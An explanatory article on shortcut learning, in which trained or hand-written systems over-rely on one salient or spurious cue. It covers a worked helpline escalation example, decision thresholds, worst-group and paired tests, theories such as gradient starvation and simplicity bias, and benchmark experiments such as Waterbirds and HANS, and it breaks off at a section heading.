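# Shortcut learning in AI systems that rely on a single salient signal

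## What it means to decide on one signal

Shortcut learning is a fault of systems that learn from examples. The system settles on a rule that gives right answers on data like its examples and wrong answers elsewhere, because the rule depends on something that merely accompanied the right answer. Image classifiers supply the best-known cases, but language models and medical prediction models have the same fault. It matters most when a system relies on one prominent signal for a decision that properly depends on several facts, such as whether to call a human, send someone to hospital or take over the controls of a vehicle. Engineers can also write such a rule by hand. A smoke alarm goes off at a certain density of smoke, whatever else is happening in the kitchen, and nobody had to train it to do that. (For some decisions one signal is enough, and the smoke alarm's may well be among them.)

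A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of written instructions. Developers supply inputs with the right answers, called labels, but not the reasons for those answers. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. A *cue* is any feature of the input that a system can use to decide, even one that has no bearing on the right answer. The *relevant factors* are the facts that the right decision depends on.

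A cue is *salient* when a system can pick it up easily, because it is strong, frequent or simple to compute. A salient cue is not necessarily reliable. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They built artificial datasets in which one feature was more predictive and another more available, and found that neural networks could rely more on the available one.

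The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that scores well on the usual tests but fails under harder conditions, when the cue it relies on no longer predicts the right answer. An older name is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to movements its trainer did not know he was making.

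Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Clever Hans Mirage* that modern models are in the same position as the horse. Other researchers study much the same problem under the names "spurious correlation", "simplicity bias" or "group robustness", and the title of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) includes several names for it.

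*Escalation* means passing a case to a more urgent level of care or attention, or to a human. An *intervention* is an action that the system takes or triggers itself, such as an alarm, a crisis message, a refusal or a control input. Medical writers often use the word more widely. For example, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) count further tests and monitoring as interventions in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. A *miss* is a failure to act when action was needed, and a *false alarm* is an action taken when none was needed. When staff sort patients by urgency, the corresponding errors are *under-triage* (assigning too little urgency) and *over-triage* (assigning too much).

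### Three faults that people run together

A *spurious cue* correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the model could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

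Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* with pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so the link between background and label is real. The background is still a spurious cue for classifying birds by their own features, but it is the relevant one for sorting the pictures by habitat. Careless data collection can also create a link that doesn't exist in the world, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

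*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the Clever Hans survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can be perfect and still spurious. They seem to be right, since a metal token that correlated perfectly with pneumonia in the training data would still be unrelated to the condition of a patient's lungs.

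An *over-weighted cue* is relevant to the answer, but the system gives it so much weight that it neglects other relevant factors. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard image networks classify as an elephant. Texture does help identify animals, but the networks largely disregard shape.

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 has the same structure: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive? *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "salience bias", in which the model calculates from a prominent detail, often a number, and overlooks a precondition of the task. The paper describes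 such details as irrelevant to the task, which is a little too strong for this example. Distance is generally a good cue for deciding whether to walk or drive, and 50 metres would be a good reason to walk to a coffee shop. Here, the unstated need to bring the car should have overruled it.

The remaining fault is *failing to act because the expected cue is absent*. Geirhos and colleagues report that networks that classify cows well on grassland fail when the cow stands on a beach, even though the whole cow is in the picture and only the grass is missing. Relying on a spurious cue such as grass can cause this fault, but so can relying on a relevant one. For example, a system that relies on chest pain to detect heart attacks can miss those that occur without it.

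Developers can remove a spurious cue from the data without losing useful information. Removing an over-weighted cue discards real information, so the better fix is to make the system consider other factors as well. Failures are hardest to notice when the cue is absent. A false alarm leaves a trace because somebody receives an unnecessary call, but when the system misses a case, its records usually contain no sign that action was needed.

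### A helpline that escalates on a keyword

In this invented example, a helpline receives 1,000 text messages, 100 of them from people in crisis. The keyword "hopeless" appears in 80 of the crisis messages and in 45 of the other 900. The system sends every message containing the keyword straight to a counsellor and leaves the rest in the ordinary queue.

It decides correctly on 80 + 855 = 935 messages, an *accuracy* of 93.5%. It catches 80 of the 100 crises, so its *recall* is 80%. Of the 125 messages it escalates, 80 are crises, so its *precision* is 64%. Many managers would accept these results.

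Then the helpline opens to a new group of users who write differently, perhaps because they are younger or writing in a second language. Their 1,000 messages again include 100 crises, but the keyword appears in only 40 of these and in 180 of the other 900.

| | Familiar users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Crises with the keyword | 80 | 40 |
| Crises without it | 20 | 60 |
| Other messages with the keyword | 45 | 180 |
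| Other messages without it | 855 | 720 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 76% |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| Precision (chance of a crisis, given the keyword) | 64% | 18% |
| Chance of a crisis without the keyword | 2.3% | 7.7% |

An expression of despair is a fair sign of crisis, so the keyword is a relevant cue, but the system gives it too much weight. The rule is the same in both columns, and the system misses 60 crises among the new users because the cue is absent.

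### What a different threshold can and cannot do

A natural reaction is to make the system more cautious, and there is a standard way to work out how cautious it should be. Let *p* be the probability that a message is a crisis, given what the system has to go on. If right decisions cost nothing, then acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false alarm, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

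*p* > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

Physicians have reasoned with thresholds of this kind since Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) generalizes the approach for machine learning and allows correct decisions to have costs too. Elkan stresses that the best decision can be to act as if the less likely outcome were true. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, so they implicitly use a threshold of 50%, which is right only when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

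If a missed crisis is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Vickers and colleagues work backward from the threshold to the ratio. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk of high-grade prostate cancer exceeds 10% is in effect treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* applies the same calculation to escalating samples for expert review. Escalating at a 5% risk weights a missed malignancy about 19 times as heavily as an unnecessary escalation, while a 30% threshold implies a ratio of about 2.3.

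With a 10% threshold, the helpline's system should escalate messages with the keyword and leave the others, as it already does, for both familiar and new users. Among familiar users, the chance of a crisis is 64% with the keyword and 2.3% without it. Among new users, it is 18% with the keyword and 7.7% without it.

The total losses support the same conclusion. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a miss as nine, the keyword rule's loss is 20 × 9 + 45 = 225 units among familiar users and 60 × 9 + 180 = 720 among new ones. Escalating everything or escalating nothing gives a loss of 900 in either group. The only other rule, escalating only the messages without the keyword, gives 1,575 and 1,080. The keyword rule therefore has the lowest loss of any rule based on this cue alone, but it still misses 60 of the 100 crises among new users.

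Moving the threshold cannot fix that, because the keyword does not distinguish the 60 missed crises from 720 ordinary messages. A single yes-or-no cue yields only two probabilities, so a threshold allows only three policies for the new users. Above 18% the system escalates nothing, between 7.7% and 18% it follows the keyword, and below 7.7% it escalates all 1,000 messages. The last policy becomes the best of the three once a miss is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm. It catches every crisis but leaves all the sorting to the counsellors.

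Checking whether a message mentions a specific plan would help distinguish the missed crises from the other messages without the keyword. Suppose that 50 of the 60 missed crises mention a plan, but only 30 of the 720 other messages do. A message with a plan but no keyword then has a 62.5% chance of being a crisis (50 out of 80), far above the threshold. If the system escalates these messages as well, misses fall from 60 to 10, false alarms rise from 180 to 210, and the total cost drops from 720 to 300.

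### Why a high average cannot reveal a shortcut

More testing among the familiar users would not have exposed the problem. Developers usually split their data at random, train the model on one part and test it on the rest. The test messages are new to the model, but the keyword appears with crises as often as in the training messages. Accuracy would therefore stay at about 93.5% whether developers tested the model on another thousand messages from familiar users or another million.

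In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fit the original images: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller). A test on similar images can't show which rule the network learned, however large the test is. *Shortcuts*, a popular account in The Gradient by some of the same researchers, notes that position and shape were both valid solutions given the training data.

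The accuracy of a rule that uses a single yes-or-no cue is one minus the share of cases in which the cue and the right answer conflict. Among the familiar users, 65 messages in 1,000 are conflicts (20 crises without the keyword and 45 other messages with it), compared with 240 in 1,000 among the new users. Accuracy therefore depends on the mix of messages at least as much as on the rule. If new users sent one message in twenty, accuracy over all messages would still be 92.6%, and hardly anyone would investigate. Among the new users alone, the keyword rule is 76% accurate, while a system that never escalated anything would be 90% accurate.

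A better figure comes from splitting the cases before scoring them. Ye and colleagues form groups by pairing each label with each value of the cue, and take the model's loss on the worst group. In terms of accuracy,

worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over all groups *g*, of P(right decision | case in *g*).

The helpline's messages fall into four groups: crises with and without the keyword, and other messages with and without it. The keyword rule is right about every message in two of these groups and wrong about every message in the other two. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore zero, even among the familiar users, where its overall accuracy was 93.5%. But this result depends on how someone chooses the groups. A team that didn't suspect the keyword and only compared new users with familiar ones would report a worst-group accuracy of 76%.

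### Paired tests

Conflicts between cue and answer may be too rare in the available data to score separately, but testers can write their own. A *paired test* runs two versions of a case that differ in one fact, to see whether the decision changes as it should. If the fact is the cue, the test measures the

cue effect = P(act | cue added) − P(act | cue left out), with the relevant factors the same in both versions.

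If the fact is a relevant factor, it measures

selectivity = P(act | factor present) − P(act | factor removed), with the cue the same in both versions.

Suppose a helpline message describes a specific plan for tonight, and one version includes the word "hopeless" while the other doesn't. The keyword rule escalates only the version with the word, so its cue effect is 1. Deleting the word is the simplest kind of *ablation*, which means removing or masking part of the input or model to see how much the decision depended on it. If both versions instead include the keyword but only one includes the plan, the rule escalates both, so its selectivity is 0.

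A cue effect above zero can be correct, because a word like "hopeless" should influence the decision when the rest of a message is ambiguous. Hermann and colleagues account for this by measuring a model's reliance on the shortcut feature and subtracting that of a statistically optimal classifier, so that only the excess counts as bias.

Measuring selectivity requires both halves of the pair. Li and colleagues therefore use two versions of the car-wash question. In one, the user wants to wash the car, so the right answer is to drive. In the other, the user wants to buy a gift card there, so the right answer is to walk. A model that recommends driving in the first version may have accounted for the need to bring the car, or it may favour driving whatever the user's goal. Similarly, a helpline that escalated every message would handle every crisis correctly but have a selectivity of zero.

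They also calculate how much a score on the constraint-present half alone can mislead. It exceeds the average score over both halves by half of the rate of applying the constraint where it is absent minus the rate of missing it where it is present. On their 100 pairs of everyday questions, Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly essentially every time the hidden constraint applied, but made the same choice 18% of the time when the constraint was absent. It ranked first of ten models on the constraint-present half and fourth on the average of both halves.

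## Why training can settle on one cue

Somebody wrote the helpline's keyword rule by hand, but a trained model can learn a similar rule without anyone choosing it. Logistic regression, one of the simplest learning methods, is enough to show how.

### A model with two weights

Suppose the label *y* is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and each example has two features. The salient feature has size 3, and its sign matches *y* 95% of the time. The weak feature has size 1, and its sign always matches *y*, so a model that used only the weak feature would never make a mistake.

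Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

A positive score means a prediction of +1. The score multiplied by *y* is the *margin*, *m*, which is positive when the prediction is right and large when the model is confidently right. Training lowers the average of the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−*m*)), also known as log-loss or cross-entropy. *Gradient descent* does this in steps, each of which moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. That direction is the average over all examples of

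*q* × *y* × (*x*₁, *x*₂), where *q* = 1 / (1 + e^*m*).

The quantity *q* is the probability the model still assigns to the wrong label, and it determines how strongly each example changes the weights.

If both weights start at zero, every margin is 0 and every *q* is one half. The average of *y* × *x*₁ is 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7 and the average of *y* × *x*₂ is 1, so the first step sets the weights in the ratio 2.7 to 1. When the cues conflict, the margin is proportional to −3 × 2.7 + 1 = −7.1, so the model follows the wrong cue.

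The size of the salient feature affects the result twice, once in the training step and once in the score. If the feature agreed with the label in a share *p* of cases, the margin on a conflicting example would be proportional to −9 × (2*p* − 1) + 1, which is negative whenever *p* is above 5/9. After one step, the model would therefore follow a cue that is right 56% of the time when it conflicts with one that is always right.

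Later steps undo this. With a step size of 1, the first step gives weights of 1.35 and 0.5. On the 95% of examples where the cues agree, the margin is now 4.55 and *q* has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.01. On the other 5%, the margin is −3.55 and *q* is 0.97. The total pull on the weak feature's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.06, and more than four-fifths of it now comes from the conflicting examples, which also pull the salient feature's weight down. By about the 23rd step the model gets the conflicting examples right as well, and with further training it comes to rely almost entirely on the weak feature.

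This model relies on a shortcut at first, then stops relying on it because of one in twenty training examples. The shortcut can become permanent if those examples are missing, if training stops too soon, or if a larger model fits them another way.

### When nothing contradicts the salient cue

If the training data has no examples in which the salient feature disagrees with the label, that feature's weight stays three times the weak feature's however long training lasts. One step of size 1 brings every margin to 5 and shrinks the gradient on the weak feature's weight from 0.5 to 0.007. Without the salient feature, the same step would leave a gradient of 0.38. The weak feature is equally informative in both cases, but when the salient feature is present, the model has almost no error left for the weak feature to correct.

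*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for a version of this effect in which frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) gave a general definition, under which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the examples where they occur.

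The proof covers two classes, two features and a cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights. To make the mathematics tractable, it also treats the neural network as *linearised*, meaning that the network's output changes linearly with its parameters. This is almost true during training when each of the network's layers contains an extremely large number of simple units. The "features" in the proof are directions that come out of a matrix calculation, and they need not match anything a person would recognise, such as a colour or a keyword.

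Gradient starvation isn't always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a network learns from a chess book where red arrows mark the best moves. Following the arrows gives perfect results on the book, so nothing pushes the network to learn chess. If every future game also had arrows, ignoring everything else would be harmless, and might even keep the network from fitting accidental details of the book. But the network would play badly in games without arrows.

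### Simple cues and large cues

The two features in the logistic example are equally simple, but one is larger. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied the advantage a feature can have from being simpler. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. A feature is simple if a single straight cut separates positive from negative examples, and complex if the two alternate in bands.

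*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Many researchers had credited it with helping neural networks do well on new data. Shah and colleagues proved that it can be extreme in a network with one hidden layer and small random starting weights, trained on data in which a simple feature and a three-band feature each predict the label perfectly. After a fixed number of steps, the network relies almost wholly on the simple feature, and its weights on the banded one have hardly moved. The theorem uses the hinge loss, under which an example stops contributing to the gradient once its margin reaches a set value. Starvation is therefore more abrupt than under the logistic loss, where an example's contribution shrinks gradually.

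In an experiment that bears directly on the logistic example, they made the simple feature only 95% predictive and left the banded features fully predictive. The networks still ignored the bands and scored about 95% on new data. Their accuracy on the training data was between 98% and almost 100%, which suggests they had fitted most of the exceptions to the simple feature one by one without learning the rule that explained them. The same networks learned the bands perfectly when the researchers removed the simple feature, so they did not lack the capacity.

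Tuning the learning rate, batch size and other settings did not help, although Shah and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the bias is unavoidable. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples may be more complex for a model than another's.

Hermann and colleagues' distinction between predictivity and availability covers both kinds of advantage. They measure availability by how much the data amplify a feature and how many layers of non-linear transformation hide it. In the logistic example, the 2.7 is the product of an amplification of 3 (availability) and a correlation with the label of 0.9 (predictivity). Hermann and colleagues criticise the theory of gradient starvation for merging availability and predictivity into one "strength". The criticism seems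 fair, because merging them hides how much of a model's reliance on a cue is excessive.

In their experiments, deeper networks were more biased towards the available feature, and non-linear networks were more biased than linear ones. They also prove that, among very wide two-layer networks, a linear network has no availability bias, while a network of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) has one. The proof again uses the linearised form of the networks, assumes that the data vary little within each class, and replaces the exact formula with a polynomial.

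### Fitting the exceptions with noise

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that linear models are not always safe from shortcut learning, so the problem in the logistic example is not limited to early training. Like the example, their data have a large cue that is usually right and a small one that is always right, but they also include a few hundred coordinates of pure noise.

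In one run, the shortcut had size 10 and agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the model had 300 inputs and 1,000 training examples. The model reached 100% accuracy in training. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. Longer training fixes this problem in the model with two weights, but it did not fix it here.

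When some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves towards the *max-margin* solution, which is the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The reliable feature needs a weight of 1 to achieve that. The shortcut is ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1, but it gets the exceptions wrong.

If the model had only the two features, the exceptions would make it rely on the reliable one. With noise coordinates, it can instead memorise the exceptions, because each example's noise identifies it like a fingerprint. Suppose the model builds its noise weights by adding up the exceptions' fingerprints, each multiplied by its label. An exception's own fingerprint then matches the weights, which raises its margin in proportion to the number of noise coordinates, *d*. For any other example, the contribution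 is a random sum that grows only with the square root of *d*. With enough coordinates, the model can therefore memorise the exceptions with small noise weights and use the shortcut for everything else. New exceptions have new fingerprints, so the model gets most of them wrong.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the reliable feature when exceptions make up less than a tenth of the training set, there are enough noise coordinates for each exception, and the shortcut is large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than examples, contrary to the common belief that only oversized models have this problem. The reliable feature is already perfect and the shortcut adds no information to it, so a model can rely on a shortcut that doesn't improve its predictions on the training distribution.

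The same work proves that a model forced to have *equal* margins on all examples would use only the reliable feature if there are fewer coordinates than examples. Some of the training methods covered later build on this result.

The linear models of Hermann and colleagues probably avoid this bias because their data differ in two ways. The two classes overlap, so no rule separates them perfectly and there is no max-margin solution for training to approach. The inputs also contain only the two features, so the model has no details unique to individual examples to memorise.

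Puli and colleagues disagree more sharply with Shah and colleagues. They blame shortcut learning on the pursuit of large margins, while Shah and colleagues complain that networks settle for a small margin when a rule that used all the features would have a larger one. Both can be right, because they measure margins in different places. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a network can have the largest possible margin in its hidden layers, where it has already transformed the data, and still have a small one in the original input.

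### What a penalty on large weights does

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study linear regression, which predicts a number and minimises the squared error. In their setup, the label depends only on a core feature, but a spurious feature is correlated with the core one. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, they replace the core feature with an unrelated one and calculate whether the output still varies with the original label. An equivalent test with pictures would put a truck in front of the blue background that used to accompany a boat and check whether the model still tends to predict "boat".

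Without any penalty on the weights, the average reliance is zero, because the fitted weights equal the true ones plus an error from label noise that averages to zero. A linear model with squared loss and enough data therefore doesn't have the problem that Puli and colleagues found with the logistic loss.

Developers often add a penalty on the weights because it usually improves accuracy on new data. A *ridge* penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which favors spreading weight over correlated features rather than concentrating it on one. Suppose the core and spurious features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the label is the core feature plus noise. With unlimited data and no penalty, the weights are 1 and 0. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.725 and 0.225. With λ = 10, both are below 0.09, and the model hardly responds to either feature.

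Bombari and Mondelli prove that, when examples sufficiently outnumber features and the components of the core feature are uncorrelated, the value of λ with the lowest ordinary test error lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still rising. The spurious feature improves predictions on familiar data, so a developer who picks the penalty by its score on such data will choose a model that relies on that feature to some degree.

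They also link the result to larger models through *random features*, a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. When it has far more units than training examples, it behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty, even if the developer sets none. The size of this penalty depends on how non-linear the units are. In their simulations, reliance on the spurious feature was clear with a common type of unit and close to zero with one that was nearly linear. This fits the finding by Hermann and colleagues that non-linearity introduces the bias, and offers a reason for it. However, the exact results for linear regression assume normally distributed data, and a network whose first layer never learns is very different from the networks people use.

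### Whether the size of the batch matters

The two-weight model computed each training step from all the examples. In practice, developers usually compute it from a small random batch. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that this choice can determine which feature a model ends up relying on.

In one model, each training example is a player in a game who can push the network towards the core feature or towards the shortcut. A player's payoff is the drop in its own loss. More players adopt the strategy with the higher payoff in the next round, while a few switch at random. The outcome is stable when all players use the core feature or when all use the shortcut. In this model, training on all the data at each step leads to the shortcut in the long run. Training on small batches leads to the core feature, because the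 grouping varies from batch to batch and gives players who use the core feature a chance to do well together.

The analysis relies on strong assumptions: the network already contains separate parts for the two features, each example carries exactly one core feature and one shortcut, and the loss is the squared error. In the main test, which used coloured handwritten digits with colour as the shortcut, the bias shrank as batches got smaller. However, the reported accuracies, 97.1% for full batches and 98.1% for small ones, come from data like the training data, so they are weak evidence of which feature the networks used.

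The optimistic half of this result, that small batches can prevent shortcuts, calls for caution. Shah and colleagues included batch size in their tuning search and still found networks that ignored the better features. Most developers already use small batches, so shortcuts would be rare if small batches were enough. Two observations from the digit experiments fit the older accounts better. The networks learned colour quickly and the digits' shape only later, much as the two-weight model does. Adding random noise to the images also increased the bias, even though the noise carried no information about the label, as we would expect if networks use noise to memorise exceptions.

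### When several rules fit equally well

In the earlier case where the salient feature always agrees with the label, weights of 2 and 0 give every training example a margin of 6, and so do weights of 0 and 6. The two models have the same training loss but disagree about every example where the two features conflict. This is *underspecification*, a term associated with D'Amour and colleagues, which means that several rules achieve the same loss on the training data. Underspecification explains why a shortcut is possible but not why training would prefer it. Simplicity, size and margins are competing explanations for that preference.

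The argument doesn't depend on the type of model, so it extends to large language models more easily than the others do. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, apply it to questions about cause and effect. A model can answer such a question by working out what would happen if somebody intervened, or by recalling which things usually occur together. If both methods produce the same text, neither the pretraining loss (which scores predictions of the next piece of text) nor a later reward for correct answers distinguishes between them. Rewarding the answer then reinforces whichever method the model used.

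This argument is hard to fault logically, but it is close to true by definition and doesn't show how often models take the wrong route. In Chang and Geng's own tests, six language models confused association with causation in 0.9% to 17.3% of scenarios.

None of the other proofs covers a large pretrained model. The calculation with two weights starts from zero, but adapting a pretrained model to a new task starts from weights that already encode many features. The linearised theories hold a network's features fixed during training, but much of pretraining consists of forming new features. Pretraining might weaken the shortcut by making a relevant factor easier to extract, or it might make a spurious cue easier to extract. The theorems can't be used to predict which will happen, so experiments are needed to find out.

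### No agreed definition of a shortcut

Li, Gai and Zhang observe that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, and they distinguish three approaches. Under the first, from Geirhos and colleagues, a shortcut fails when the data change. The second requires that the feature's link with the label is not causal. The third counts features that tiny, deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. A feature can meet one definition but not another. For example, a patient's age may predict an illness in every hospital without causing it, which would make it a shortcut under the second definition but not the first.

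Their own definition compares two features at a time. It uses pairs of examples that differ in one feature and match in the other, and checks whether the model's outputs differ when the labels don't. The feature that misleads the model more is a shortcut relative to the other. They prove that, if a perfect core feature exists, every model with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has some shortcut relative to that feature. This makes the definition very broad, because the model's own output counts as a feature under their rules and qualifies as a shortcut whenever the model makes mistakes, even random ones.

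Researchers have not settled on definitions of "feature" or "simple" either. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work relied on partly artificial datasets because it lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one only for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues measure simplicity by counting the pieces of the boundary between classes. For Bombari and Mondelli, a spurious feature is simple when most of its variation lies in a few directions, as with a background that looks much the same from picture to picture. By Shah and colleagues' measure, the two cues in the logistic example are equally simple, yet training favours one of them from the first step.

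Most of these theories also assume that a single feature determines the right answer, such as the shape of a digit or the body of a bird. Many decisions to escalate have no such feature. A triage nurse, for example, weighs several facts that are informative but not conclusive, and the usual mistake is to give one of them too much weight rather than to rely on a spurious cue. Of the accounts above, Hermann and colleagues' comes closest to that situation, because it allows both features to be fallible and treats some reliance on the more available one as correct.

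## Experiments with planted cues in image and text classifiers

The proofs in the previous section cover small or simplified networks. To study other networks, researchers plant a cue in the training data, such as a colour or a patterned overlay, and choose how often it matches the label. Then they test the trained network on *conflict cases*, in which the cue points to the wrong label.

A conflict test measures how often the network gives the right answer and how often it gives the answer the cue points to. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because the network can also give a third answer. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports both rates for robots that follow instructions in words. In training, each task comes with its own irrelevant visual cue, and the test swaps the cues. An attempt counts as a shortcut only if the robot tries the task paired with that cue in training. A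 robot that merely performed worse in an unfamiliar scene would have a low success rate but not a high shortcut rate.

The experimenter can change the cue and leave the rest of the image the same, so any change in the classifier's decision must be due to the cue. Varying how often the cue matches the label across training runs also shows whether the training data created the reliance. Few studies of models that are already trained can establish either point as firmly. The weakness of the design is that the experimenter decides how convenient the cue is, and real data may seldom contain one as good.

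### When several cues are equally good

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made the cues equally predictive of the label, which removed the most obvious reason for a network to favour one of them. They named their set-up WCST-ML after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to check whether a person can switch from one sorting rule to another.

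Suppose there are three classes, and in training every red object is a square, every green one an ellipse and every blue one a triangle. A network can then classify every training example correctly using either colour or shape alone. The researchers test the network on all nine combinations of colour and shape and score its answers twice, first with colour as the correct label and then with shape. A network that uses only colour scores 100% when colour is the label and 33.3% when shape is, because colour and shape indicate the same class in only three of the nine combinations.

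In the main experiment, Scimeca and colleagues gave networks four cues at once: colour, size, shape and orientation. They trained a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network (which scans a picture with small filters) and a vision transformer (which cuts it into patches and relates them to one another), each from ten random starting points. All three relied on colour far more than on any other cue. The plain network and the transformer were close to 100% accurate when scored by colour and at chance when scored by any other cue. The convolutional network also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, size became dominant.

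Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as the equally good cues. Networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated as colour had. The three cues together did not explain the networks' perfect accuracy on faces like those in training, so the researchers suspect that the networks had found another cue that nobody had labelled.

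To explain the order, they measured how large a network has to be to learn each cue. The smallest version of their convolutional network that could fit the labels with under 1% error had about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. For orientation, even 273,000 parameters were not enough. This order matches the convolutional network's preferences and fits the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues described. The measure comes from a convolutional network, so it may only show that colour is easy for that kind of network, but this is less of a concern because the other two architectures favoured colour just as strongly.

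Scimeca and colleagues also took networks they had trained to use one particular cue, shifted their weights at random and retrained them on the ambiguous data. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that had used another cue relied more on colour as the shifts grew. Networks can therefore classify by shape or orientation, but ordinary training on such data rarely produces this behaviour and easily removes it.

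A network's preference for an easy cue can weaken when that cue becomes less reliable. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), a network favoured a simple visual cue over more abstract symbols when both were present. After the researchers added examples in which the simple cue was misleading, the network used the symbols as well.

### Waterbirds and HANS

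Two older benchmarks made conflict cases a standard test. The first is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of land or water, so that background and bird matched in 95% of the training pictures:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
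| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A standard network reached an average accuracy of about 97% on new pictures but only about 60% on its worst group. In one training picture in twenty, the bird does not match the background. The two-weight model had the same share of exceptions, and they eventually corrected it. The network classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but still got many new pictures of waterbirds on land wrong. We would expect this if it had memorised the exceptions, as in the linear models of Puli and colleagues.

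Despite the low score, the network's earlier layers had learned what waterbirds look like, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) showed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that retraining only the final layer on balanced data removes most of the gap.

HANS tests whether text classifiers rely on a misleading cue, as Waterbirds does for image classifiers, but its cue occurred in the training data without being planted. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In a widely used training set for this task, a second sentence made up entirely of words from the first usually does follow. The researchers wrote the HANS cases so that it doesn't. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not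 imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, then one of the strongest language models, did well on ordinary test sentences, but on these cases it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing.

Later language models did better on HANS. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that this was because pretrained models generalise well from the few training examples that contradict the cue. When such examples were scarce, the pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

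Researchers have published on both benchmarks for years, so a good score from a current model could mean that its developers had already corrected for these particular cues or that its training data covered them.

### How reliable the cue is during training

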